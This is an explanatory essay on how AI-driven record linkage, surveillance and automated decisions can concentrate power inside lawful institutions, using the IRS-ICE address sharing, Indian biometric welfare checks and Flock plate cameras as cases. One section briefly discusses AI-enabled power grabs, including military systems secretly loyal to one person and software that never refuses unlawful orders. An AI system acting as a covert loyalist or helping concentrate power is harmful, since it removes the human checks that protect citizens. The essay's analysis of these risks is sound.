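# How AI-enabled surveillance, prediction and coordination can concentrate power inside legitimate institutions

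## How power can concentrate while elections, courts and contracts remain

Power concentrates inside a legitimate institution when effective control over its decisions passes to fewer people while the institution stays lawful. Elections still take place on time, courts still sit and contracts still bind. This could always happen in governments and large firms. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because it reduces the labor needed for work that used to require many people, such as matching records, watching people, predicting what they will do, issuing decisions about them and supervising the staff who carry out those decisions.

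Governments use AI widely. As of 13 April 2026, the US government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, 1,818 of them in pilot or in operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The inventory counts a transcription tool and a fraud detector equally, so the total is weak evidence of who gains power from these uses.

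### Reach, checks and two kinds of limit

Institutional reach is the number of people an institution can observe, judge and act on with a given staff and budget. Suppose forty tax inspectors can examine two thousand returns a year by hand. If software that sorts the returns lets them act on two hundred thousand, the office's reach has grown a hundredfold with the same legal powers and payroll. Power concentrates when effective control over decisions shifts to fewer people, whether or not the formal rules change. A check is anything that lets someone outside a decision delay, reverse or expose it. Courts, votes, auditors and officials who refuse to carry out orders are all checks.

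Institutions are limited both by law and by what they can manage in practice. An institution may have too few staff to look at everyone, its records may be split between offices that spell the same name differently, and some of the people needed to carry out an order may refuse. Nobody designed most of these practical limits. They protect tax cheats as well as dissidents, and they keep some people from getting money they are entitled to, but much everyday liberty has depended on them. When AI removes one of these limits, the law doesn't have to change, so there may be nothing for a legislature to vote on or a court to strike down.

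Perhaps the largest practical limit on rulers' power is their need for other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, notes that states have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, draws a parallel between income from AI and income from oil or other natural resources. States that live off such resources instead of broad taxation consistently show weaker democratic accountability. The parallel is suggestive, but nobody has yet been able to observe whether income from AI would affect politics in the same way.

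### Aggrandisement and legibility

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo describes executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright. She counts five in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. A slower process, which she calls executive aggrandisement, has become more common. An elected executive stays in office and uses legal steps to weaken the checks on its power one by one. Each step is either put to some sort of vote or lawfully decreed by a freely elected official, so the executive can present it as the people's will.

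Turkey is her main example. In 2010 a referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law allowed the national intelligence agency to collect any data from any entity in the country without asking a judge. This removed a legal limit on what the agency could collect, but did not settle how much of that data it could use in practice. Aggrandisement can also be popular and come with policies that help people. Rafael Correa remade Ecuador's institutions while poverty was falling steeply, and 64 percent of voters backed the new constitution.

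In Bermeo's cases, somebody changes a rule. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott examines what officials can know, which can change even when the rules don't. Scott calls a society legible when names, plots of land, measures and roads follow a standard scheme that a distant office can record and compare. The premodern state had no such scheme and was "partially blind" to its subjects' wealth, whereabouts and even identity.

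Scott's later restatement, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), illustrates this with surnames in the Florentine census of 1427. A third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, which matches the reach of the state's administration almost perfectly. The census failed, largely because Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate. Without such registers, outsiders had to rely on local guides who might mislead them, and this dependence was also a check on the state, though an erratic one.

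Scott argues that legibility can help or harm people. Several towns in one part of Connecticut have a "Durham Road", so an ambulance dispatcher there needs the name "Route 77" to send help to the right place. The same registers serve poor relief, public health and political surveillance. In Scott's account, a full-scale disaster also requires an overconfident faith in planning society from above, an authoritarian state ready to use force for the plan, and a civil society too weak to resist. He extends the analysis to large companies, though for them simplification has to be profitable.

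A coup illegally replaces the ruler or frees the current one from the constitution all at once. In aggrandisement, a sitting ruler uses the law to dismantle whatever might stop them. Greater legibility lets the same officials do more, and may do so without changing their offices or the rules.

### From a record to an order

An institution must do five things to act on large numbers of people. It must link records by deciding which entries in different databases belong to the same person. It must also observe what people do and say, predict what they are hiding or will do next, decide what happens to them, and direct its staff to carry out the decision.

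Different kinds of software help at different points. A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. From ten thousand old benefit claims, each marked as fraudulent or not, it can learn which features tended to go with fraud. It then gives each new claim a risk score, a number that ranks the claimant by estimated chance of fraud. A large language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which has made it able to summarise, sort, translate and draft. It can read the messages and case notes that clerks had no time for. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by using other software. For example, it can search a database, fill in a form, send a letter and check for a reply. Agents can therefore join the five jobs together without a person in between.

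In an invented case, a woman claims housing benefit. Matching software links her claim to a tenancy register and a payroll file, and confuses her with a woman who has a nearly identical name and a well-paid job. Number-plate cameras record her car most nights outside a second address, where she is nursing her mother. A model trained on earlier investigations gives her a high risk score. The benefits system suspends her payment, and a language model writes the letter. Her caseworker knows about the mother but can no longer restore a payment without a supervisor's code. Everyone has acted within the rules, and the matching error has carried through every later step.

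### What different people expect

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes the extreme end of this process, where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. She sees three routes to it, probably in combination. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an existing institution, for instance through military systems secretly loyal to one person. Economic forces could make an AI company so rich that governments depend on its taxes and lose their financial interest in healthy, productive citizens. Epistemic interference would weaken people's ability to understand events and organise against them, through persuasion campaigns, biased AI advisers, secrecy or events moving too fast to follow.

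All of this assumes that AI can replace the people whose cooperation leaders now need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and anyone who runs something that large must persuade the workforce that the project is at least tolerable. If AI replaced most of those workers, that persuasion would become unnecessary. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where automated party machinery picks candidates who suit the big technology companies and voters settle for generous handouts.

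Hadshar says there would be little to fear if everyone's abilities grew equally. If AI had stopped advancing at the level it had reached when she spoke, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her case therefore depends on how far the best systems pull ahead and who may use them. It is a forecast, and she calls the economic route in particular quite speculative.

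*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the American executive against Congress and the courts unless policy counteracts this. Rozenshtein had already made this argument about the presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). The executive acts as one body and has the most tasks to automate, whereas Congress can act only when enough of its members agree. Human subordinates also check the executive by sometimes refusing unlawful orders, partly because a later government may prosecute them, and by leaking information, as they did about the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Software built to obey and keep secrets would by default do neither. None of the three scholars would bar AI from public administration, and some want it to play a large part there.

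People who regard capable administration as a public good start with the harm that a weak state permits. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound's *perhaps sometimes* (2010), recalls that Flavius Apion, a landlord under the emperor Justinian, had hired men beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor's poor view of the countryside did not make those tenants free. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) generalizes the point in a formal model, in which effective statehood rises with coercive control, fiscal capacity, administrative capability and legal credibility, and improving one helps more when the others are strong. Courts that cannot enforce their judgments thus provide only part of what people want from them.

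This seems right, and software that found people who had never claimed the benefits they were owed would be a good example. But in the model, better administration also raises the return on coercion. DeLong's example has a similar problem. As he points out, Apion, the landlord, also headed Justinian's bureaucracy, so he would have received better information about the countryside before the emperor did.

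Some people expect AI to spread power instead. 80,000 Hours sets out their reasons: competition may keep strong models available to ordinary people, developers may be unable to stay far ahead of their rivals, and voters, journalists and civil society will defend the power they have. AI might also make direct democracy easier by summarising what large numbers of people want. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a small working example from Taiwan, which in 2024 convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms to discuss deepfake advertisements. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, and a law passed with support from several parties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also see open-weight models as a counterweight, because anyone with enough computing power can download and adapt them, though the hardware comes from few suppliers.

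The argument that AI spreads power is stronger for tools than for authority. A benefit claimant can use a good language model to write a better appeal, but she still cannot see the ministry's linked files or restart the payment. Dividing a system among many operators does not by itself protect people either. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, ranging from licence-plate readers in the United States to a policing platform in China. They found that fragmented systems can also serve authoritarian practices, because it becomes unclear which party is responsible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats neither concentration nor diffusion as automatically safe, and argues that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

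### Three questions for any case

Without settling those forecasts, we can ask whether any particular system increases an office's reach, who controls the added reach, and whether the affected person can contest the result. Increased reach alone means the office is more capable, which may be beneficial.

It is easy to overestimate how much new software extends officials' reach. A ministry may buy software that its staff ignore, or link its files so badly that the matches are useless. Useful evidence would compare how many people each official observes, judges or acts upon before and after the software is introduced.

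The person at the top does not necessarily control the reach that AI adds. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the administrative machinery can come to direct the state in practice, because it determines what information reaches the nominal rulers and what goes into the default draft, while those rulers keep their ceremonial role. Some control may also pass to the company that supplies the model. Auditors and parliamentary committees can use the same search tool, which strengthens a check on power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that democracy is stable only if the state's capacity and society's capacity to check the state grow roughly in tandem.

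Contestability is how feasible it is for an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it reversed in time. It is harder to maintain when an AI system can process millions of decisions, because appeals and judicial review developed around caseworkers who handle hundreds. The woman in the invented case has a right of appeal and, on the facts, should win, but if the hearing comes in five months and the rent is due in two weeks, the right protects her much less than it appears to on paper. The relevant figures are therefore how many people learn the real reason for a decision, how many challenge it, and how long a reversal takes compared with how long they can manage without the money.

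## Linking records collected for different purposes

Record linkage means matching records that belong to the same person. This step failed in the invented housing case, where a computer mixed up two women's records and every later step repeated the mistake. Linkage would be trivial if every database identified each person by the same reliable number. Most don't, so the software has to compare names, dates of birth and addresses, which people may share, change or misspell.

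### Scoring a pair of records

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave a mathematical form to earlier work by Howard Newcombe and colleagues. Their method remains the most widely used, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field. It compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person, which is below 1 because people move house and clerks mistype. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. Agreement on date of birth is much stronger evidence of a match than agreement on sex, because u is tiny for date of birth and about a half for sex.

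An analyst who already knows whether some pairs of records match can find m and u by counting, as in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020). The share of matched pairs that agree on a field gives m, and the share of unmatched pairs that agree on it gives u. Without such pairs, the analyst can use a statistical procedure to estimate both from the unlabelled files.

A field adds log2(m/u) points to the pair's score if the two records agree on it, and log2((1−m)/(1−u)) points if they disagree. The second value is negative whenever m is larger than u. Each extra point doubles the estimated odds that the two records describe one person. Suppose a benefit claim and a payroll entry both carry the name Anna Kowalska and the same date of birth, but different postcodes. The calculation below uses invented values for m and u.

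| Field | Result | m | u | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 |
| First name | agrees | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.49 |
| Date of birth | agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.57 |
| Postcode | disagrees | 0.80 | 0.0001 | −2.32 |
| Total | | | | 29.63 |

The office then sets two thresholds. It links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. If the upper threshold is 28, the software treats the claimant and the employee as one woman. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two chosen error rates, this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to the clerk, a result that *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) restates. The office still has to choose the error rates. Raising the upper threshold joins fewer strangers but misses more true matches. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls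 the choice of thresholds subjective. An office that wants to process millions of records without paying clerks can set both thresholds to the same value, so that nobody reviews the doubtful pairs.

Adding up the points assumes that, once we know whether two records match, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more or less likely. Twins violate this assumption because they share a surname, a date of birth and often an address, so the total overstates the evidence that they are one person. The original method also judges each pair separately, so it can attach one payroll entry to several claimants.

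### Errors across a whole population

Anna Kowalska's score means that this pattern of agreement is about 830 million times more likely if the records belong to one woman than if they belong to two. The reliability of the match also depends on the size of the payroll file. If the file has 100 million entries and only one is hers, the odds against any particular entry being hers are about 100 million to one before any comparison. Combining the two figures gives odds of roughly 8 to 1 in favour of the match, so about one such link in nine would be wrong. To be 99 percent sure in a file that size, the office would need a score of about 33.

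Small error rates also affect many people when software links millions of records. At a false-match rate of 0.1 percent, software that links 100 million records attaches 100,000 of them to the wrong person, though its supplier could truthfully advertise 99.9 percent accuracy.

Newer matching software replaces the table of points with a machine-learning model that learns from pairs people have already labelled. It can learn that a shared surname means less when the address is also the same, so it doesn't need the independence assumption. Language models can also recognise that Bill may be William, or extract a name and street from a free-text case note that the older method couldn't use, which makes many more files linkable. However, the effect of scale stays the same, and matches may become harder to contest. An official could use the points for each field in a Fellegi-Sunter score to show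 Anna Kowalska that her date of birth had caused the trouble, but a neural network doesn't provide such a breakdown.

### Why a linked file gives more power

A tax office has people's addresses but no list of those whom a court has ordered to leave the country. An immigration agency has that list but often lacks current addresses. Linking the two files lets the government send officers to the right homes without collecting any new information.

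Each link also makes further links easier. Once software has matched a payroll entry to a tax number, it can add any other file containing that number with little extra work. Ten databases can be paired in 45 ways, and the people who supplied the data will have thought about very few of them. This is partly why purpose limitation exists, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be freely used for another. The erosion of that rule is called function creep, the gradual use of data or a system for purposes beyond the original one. The recent history of tax records in the United States shows how this can happen without any change to the statute.

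### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Watergate exposed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Nixon. Congress responded by barring the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, from sharing such information unless the recipient met stringent conditions (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). One exception, section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code, covers criminal investigations unrelated to tax. A request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and only officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information.

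In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos" between agencies. On 7 April the secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security agreed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use the exception to taxpayer confidentiality to ask for addresses, including those of people under criminal investigation for staying after a final removal order. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the deal, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*. The agency's chief counsel, Andrew De Mello, later refused a demand for more than seven million addresses as unlawful and lost his post two days afterwards. Engineers were building software to answer requests in bulk. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) quotes an IRS engineer who had read the plans and thought it "extremely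 likely" that Homeland Security would get incorrect addresses.

On 27 June ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. On 7 August the IRS sent 47,289 addresses, 3.7 percent of those requested. The government later told a judge that one ICE employee had received them all.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reconstructed the matching procedure in *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026). The procedure was automated and did not score matches. A filter checked only that ICE's address field was filled in and included a five- or nine-digit number that could be a ZIP code. If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, the software matched the number and name against IRS records and released the address on file without comparing it with ICE's. This route produced 42,695 of the disclosures, about 90 percent. If ICE had not supplied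 a number, the name and address had to match IRS records exactly.

The procedure accepted invalid or incomplete addresses and rejected genuine matches. Entries of the form "FAILED TO PROVIDE", followed by a nonexistent ZIP code, passed the filter. So did an entry with a five-digit house number and no ZIP code. Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* recounts the district judge's remark that "Don't Care 12345" would have been good enough. The procedure also failed to match "Jane Mary Doe" with "Jane Doe" and "AVENUE" with "AVE", so an abbreviation probably kept ICE from obtaining the addresses of some people it was looking for.

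The IRS and a judge counted the errors very differently. The IRS estimated that for less than 5 percent of the people it matched, or fewer than about 2,400, ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS broke the law "approximately 42,695 times", as FedScoop reported in *IRS broke the law more than 40K times by sharing addresses*. She counted every disclosure the IRS made using taxpayer numbers, because the IRS had not confirmed for any of them that ICE's request contained the taxpayer's address.

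Neither count measures mistaken identity. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so agreement on it alone adds about 30 points, roughly as much as Anna Kowalska's whole score, and the name had to agree as well. Most of these links may therefore have been both correct and unlawful. TIGTA looked for examples of bad matches but did not count them, so its work doesn't show how many addresses belonged to the wrong person.

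The audit worked as a check, but slowly. TIGTA raised the problem with the IRS in November and December 2025, the IRS reviewed the data by hand, and the government told the courts on 11 February 2026. By then, ICE had held the addresses for six months. TIGTA also found that ICE had not resolved security weaknesses from a 2023 review and had missed three deadlines for reporting on repairs. A follow-up inspection did not take place because the ICE and Homeland Security team that handled it was furloughed during a partial government shutdown.

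### What the courts have blocked

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) follows three lawsuits. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the federal appeals court in Washington declined in February 2026 to block the agreement. The court read the exception as plainly allowing the IRS to release addresses in response to a complete request, and refused to add a limit on mass requests that Congress had not written. It did not consider how the agencies had carried out the agreement.

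In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, Kollar-Kotelly blocked the data exchange in November 2025, and the same appeals court upheld the injunction on 8 September 2026. It held that the procedure was probably unlawful because ICE did not have to supply any address for the taxpayer and because the answers were not restricted to officers working on the particular case. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the practice "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

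In the third case, on 5 February 2026, a Massachusetts judge barred ICE and Homeland Security from using the data they already had, citing a "high potential for misidentification". The government appealed. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the appeal judges suggested at an October hearing that the government's reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns.

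All of these rulings are preliminary, and the two from Washington together leave room for the practice to continue. ICE could return with a file that had a real address for every person, and the reasoning in *Centro* would support an answer in bulk. The requirement that officers be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation is harder to meet. The government had argued that an officer can meet it in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of agency data, but the district court said that passing information along is not enough. If that reading survives, the number of lawful disclosures will depend on how many investigators are actually working on cases, and better matching software won't increase it.

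ICE has meanwhile looked elsewhere for data. TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the agency agreed in June 2026 to a data subscription for individual taxpayer identification numbers, which the IRS can issue to people without legal status. The stated purpose is fraud investigation, but critics say such purchases circumvent the court orders. The numbers are useful for linking records, since taxpayer numbers produced nine-tenths of the IRS matches.

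### Social Security data

The Social Security number makes much American record linkage easy, and officials also use it in SAVE, the federal system for checking citizenship. A federal judge in Maryland ordered the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that the Trump administration created in 2025, to stop accessing sensitive data held by the Social Security Administration, which issues the number. The Supreme Court let access resume in June 2025 while the case continued.

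The judge has since opened discovery into allegations that DOGE flouted the orders, and refused to rescind that decision, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. Discovery lets the challengers demand documents and testimony. Allowing it means that the judge considers the allegations worth investigating, but it is not a finding that they are true. Delay matters in such cases because copied data is hard to recall, even after a later ruling. In the tax case, the appeals court said that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

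### Biometric identity checks in India

Reliably matching a person to the right record can also stop officials from stealing. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where the government introduced Smartcards that confirmed recipients' identities biometrically before they were paid. The cards were used for pensions for people unable to work and for a scheme that guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, received the cards.

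After two years, only about half of the payments in the treated subdistricts used the system. The economists compared whole subdistricts regardless of who had a card, so their results reflect the government's patchy rollout. Workers spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and got their money roughly six to ten days sooner. Household earnings from the work scheme rose by 24 percent while government spending on it stayed the same. Leakage, the money that disappears between the treasury and the intended recipient, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent. The estimated saving of $38.5 million a year was more than nine times what the system cost for that scheme.

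Access to work improved too. Officials had been claiming wages in the names of people who received neither work nor pay. Fingerprint checks made this harder, and officials seem to have found it easier to provide the work. The share of households that reported working on the scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points, from a base of 42 percent. The Smartcards thus weakened the local officials who had controlled the paperwork, and much of the gain went to labourers.

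Biometrics account for only part of the improvement. The reform also moved the point of payment closer to villages and changed which organisations handled the money. Payments became faster in the villages that switched, even for people without cards, but leakage fell only among cardholders. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. It does show that people without a card could still collect their money.

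The same economists found a much worse trade-off in the state of Jharkhand, where the government required stricter biometric identification for subsidised food rations. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) combines a large randomised experiment with natural experiments, which use differences in treatment that the researchers did not create. Corruption fell again, but this time between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

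The two states ran different programmes, so the strictness of the check may not explain the whole difference, but it is the most likely explanation for much of the exclusion. In the IRS case, a missed match spared the person, because the agency sent no address to ICE, whereas in a ration shop it means going home without grain. An institution that sets a strict threshold is therefore deciding who is harmed by its errors, and those people usually have no say in the decision. Drawing on more than a decade of research into these systems, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend an offline fallback for people the machine fails to recognise, and advise governments to put the recipient's experience ahead of budget savings. A fallback gives dishonest officials some room to cheat, but without one a hungry household can be refused grain because a fingerprint reader is broken.

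## The falling cost of watching people and reading what they write

Linking files gives an office only what someone has already recorded. To learn more, it has to watch people, and until recently that took many hours of paid staff time. In the invented housing case, number-plate cameras recorded the claimant's car outside her mother's home most nights. No benefits office would have paid officers to sit in that street for weeks to learn that.

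### What it cost to follow a car

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the cost of following one vehicle around a city, day and night, without the driver noticing. They valued an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following the vehicle by car takes five cars, enough to cover every direction and keep one ahead of the target. A radio beeper hidden on the vehicle cuts the team to two agents in one car. A GPS tracker takes about four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, and has a monthly fee of $40. A phone company can supply a phone's location without any agent leaving the office.

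| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location, cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The legal scholar Harry Surden had described costs like these as structural privacy rights, practical barriers that protect people much as a law would. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about GPS tracking, Justice Samuel Alito similarly wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani turned this idea into a rule of thumb, under which a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, and the law should then replace the protection that expense used to give. By this rule, the beeper does not violate that expectation,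 because it costs more than a third as much as using five cars, but the GPS tracker does, because it costs about 1/300 as much as the beeper.

They admit that a tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They also respond to the objection that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. They welcome efficiency, but argue that a sudden large increase in police power needs new limits to prevent abuse.

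These estimates cover only the cost of collecting location data. They leave out equipment and the work of going through the results. People still did most of that work in 2014, but language models have since made much of it cheap as well.

### The price of reading a million people's messages

Suppose an agency holds every message that one million people send in a day, at 50 messages each and 40 tokens per message. A token, the unit AI companies use to bill for text, is usually a word or part of one. That makes 50 million messages, or 2 billion tokens. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens of input for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, so having it read everything once would cost $200. People spending ten seconds on each message would need about 139,000 hours, or 17,000 eight-hour shifts. At $50 an hour, they would cost almost $7 million a day.

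A useful system would also need about 500 tokens of instructions and a 100-token written summary for each person, which would raise the cost to $300 a day. The same job on GPT-6 Astra, the company's most expensive GPT-6 model, would cost about $30,000, still less than half a percent of the human wage bill.

Other suppliers charge somewhat more. Reading the 2 billion tokens costs $600 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, or half that if the agency can wait for batch processing. At the rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the job would cost $440 off-peak and $880 at peak hours with the Chinese company's V4 Flash. Prices can also change within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80 percent three weeks after launch. That lowered the cost of this job from about $2,000 to $400.

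The calculation assumes that the agency already has the messages. End-to-end encryption hides their content even from the company that carries them, and cheaper reading doesn't help an agency that can't get the text.

It also leaves out errors and follow-up. If the model wrongly flags one message in 10,000, it produces 5,000 false alarms a day. Investigators who spend half an hour on each would cost $125,000 a day, more than 400 times the software bill. An agency therefore still needs many people to check alarms, though not to read every message, unless it is willing to put 5,000 names on a list without checking them.

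### Location and browsing records for sale

Governments can get access to some personal data by buying it from data brokers. Personal data that anyone can buy this way is called commercially available information. Much of it comes from phone apps that collect their users' locations, often without the users realising that the data will be sold.

American agencies have bought personal data from companies for decades. Gilmore (2025) recounts in *Law Enforcement's Use of Commercially Acquired Information* that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a company identified one of the hijackers and several of the FBI's top suspects using only a commercial database. By the 2005 fiscal year, the FBI had about $11 million in contracts with data brokers.

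The datasets have since grown much larger. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day, in some cases including people's browsing history and the contents of their communications. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance. Agencies also maintain that the Supreme Court's warrant requirement for phone location records applies only when they compel a company to hand over data, not when they buy it.

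Analysts could combine these sources before language models existed. Palantir's Gotham, for example, can assemble a person's routines and contacts into a "pattern of life". But such tools typically relied on shared identifiers, such as a phone number, and needed analysts to sort information into categories first. A language model doesn't need shared identifiers or presorted information. It also lets an analyst start with a trait instead of a name, by asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against ICE or organise an anti-abortion rally.

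Deleting names from location data gives people little protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites earlier research which found that four points in time and space are enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Inferring what those people believe or intend is much less certain. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent. That gives an analyst reason to distrust a model's confident answers, though the study measured overconfidence rather than how often models are wrong about someone's politics.

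Gilmore defends government purchases, arguing that a ban would damage counterterrorism while foreign governments kept buying the same data. A 2022 report to the US Director of National Intelligence also found the data extremely valuable, but recommended narrower purchases and stricter approval for sensitive material. Some agencies have set their own limits. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps phone locations from inside the United States in a separate database that staff need special permission to search. Foreign purchases are a good reason to restrict what brokers may sell to anyone, which Gilmore also wants Congress to do, but a weaker reason to let each agency decide how much it may buy.

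### Number-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, supplies police with roadside cameras that photograph every passing car and record its plate, make, model and colour, along with the time and place. Police can search these records nationwide. The network has more than 80,000 cameras, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The Flaw reports that it makes 20 billion vehicle scans a month.

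Image recognition lets police search for a vehicle without knowing its licence plate. In June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, searched 425 camera networks in connection with a "No Kings" protest, part of a nationwide movement against government overreach. They appear to have been looking for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, has drawn attention to a newer feature that flags vehicles whose movements look suspicious, so police using it no longer need to suspect a driver before they search.

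EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of protest-related searches. Tulsa police ran at least 38 of them. In Lubbock, Texas, officers searched for one Tennessee license plate across 5,966 networks and gave the reason as "protest veh". The California Highway Patrol logged dozens of searches in one day about an operation by an animal-rights group. In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies used stereotyped language about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

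Some of the protest searches were meant to protect demonstrators. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that somebody planned to cause harm during protests. Other searches are harder to classify. Border Patrol ran seven for a motorist who had shown agents his middle finger and then allegedly slowed down in front of their vehicle, forcing it to brake hard. Its officer recorded the reason as assault on an agent, and the motorist later faced a federal charge.

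Flock Safety's *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* responds that reported misuse is a small fraction of activity, and that its cameras take pictures at single points in time and cannot track people. Flock is right about the fraction, since even a thousand protest searches would be less than 0.01 percent of the total. But EFF could count only the searches in which an officer typed a protest-related term, and about a fifth of all searches gave a vague reason such as "investigation". Although each photograph shows where a car was at one moment, a search across thousands of networks can show where it has been for as long as the photographs are kept. According to a handout for the New Mexico Legislature, the limit on keeping them is three minutes in New Hampshire, with exceptions for wanted vehicles, and 30 months in Georgia.

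The network also lets distant agencies use cameras that a town bought for its own streets. Border Patrol had direct access during a trial in early 2025, which Flock says it has since paused. Federal immigration officers have also obtained data through local police who ran searches for them or lent them logins. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites prosecutions of officers who abused similar access, using location databases to stalk former partners.

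Search logs are a check on this surveillance, because EFF could not have counted the searches without them. Local votes are another check. Dozens of cities have cancelled their contracts with Flock, according to Laperruque (2026), in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*.

If cameras misread one plate in a thousand, 20 billion scans a month would produce 20 million errors. Most would do no harm, since an error sends police after someone only if the misread plate matches one they are looking for, but some drivers would still face arrest. The Flaw describes a driver named Upchurch, who was arrested after a Flock alert. The judge reportedly said that Flock had made a mistake, and Upchurch received $35,000 in a settlement with the officer who arrested him.

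### Face recognition

Face recognition is harder to avoid than tracking through a car or phone, which people can leave at home. The software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known people, such as those on a police watchlist. Cameras that once needed a human viewer can now search for many people at once.

Small error rates also add up in face recognition. If 50,000 people pass a camera in a day and the watchlist has 1,000 faces, the software makes 50 million comparisons. With one false match per million comparisons, it would wrongly identify about 50 passers-by that day even if nobody on the list was there. As with record linkage, a stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more people who are on the list.

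The errors may also fall mostly on particular groups. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nearly 200 algorithms in 2019, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons. Some algorithms did much better, so a police force's choice of supplier can determine who gets stopped by mistake.

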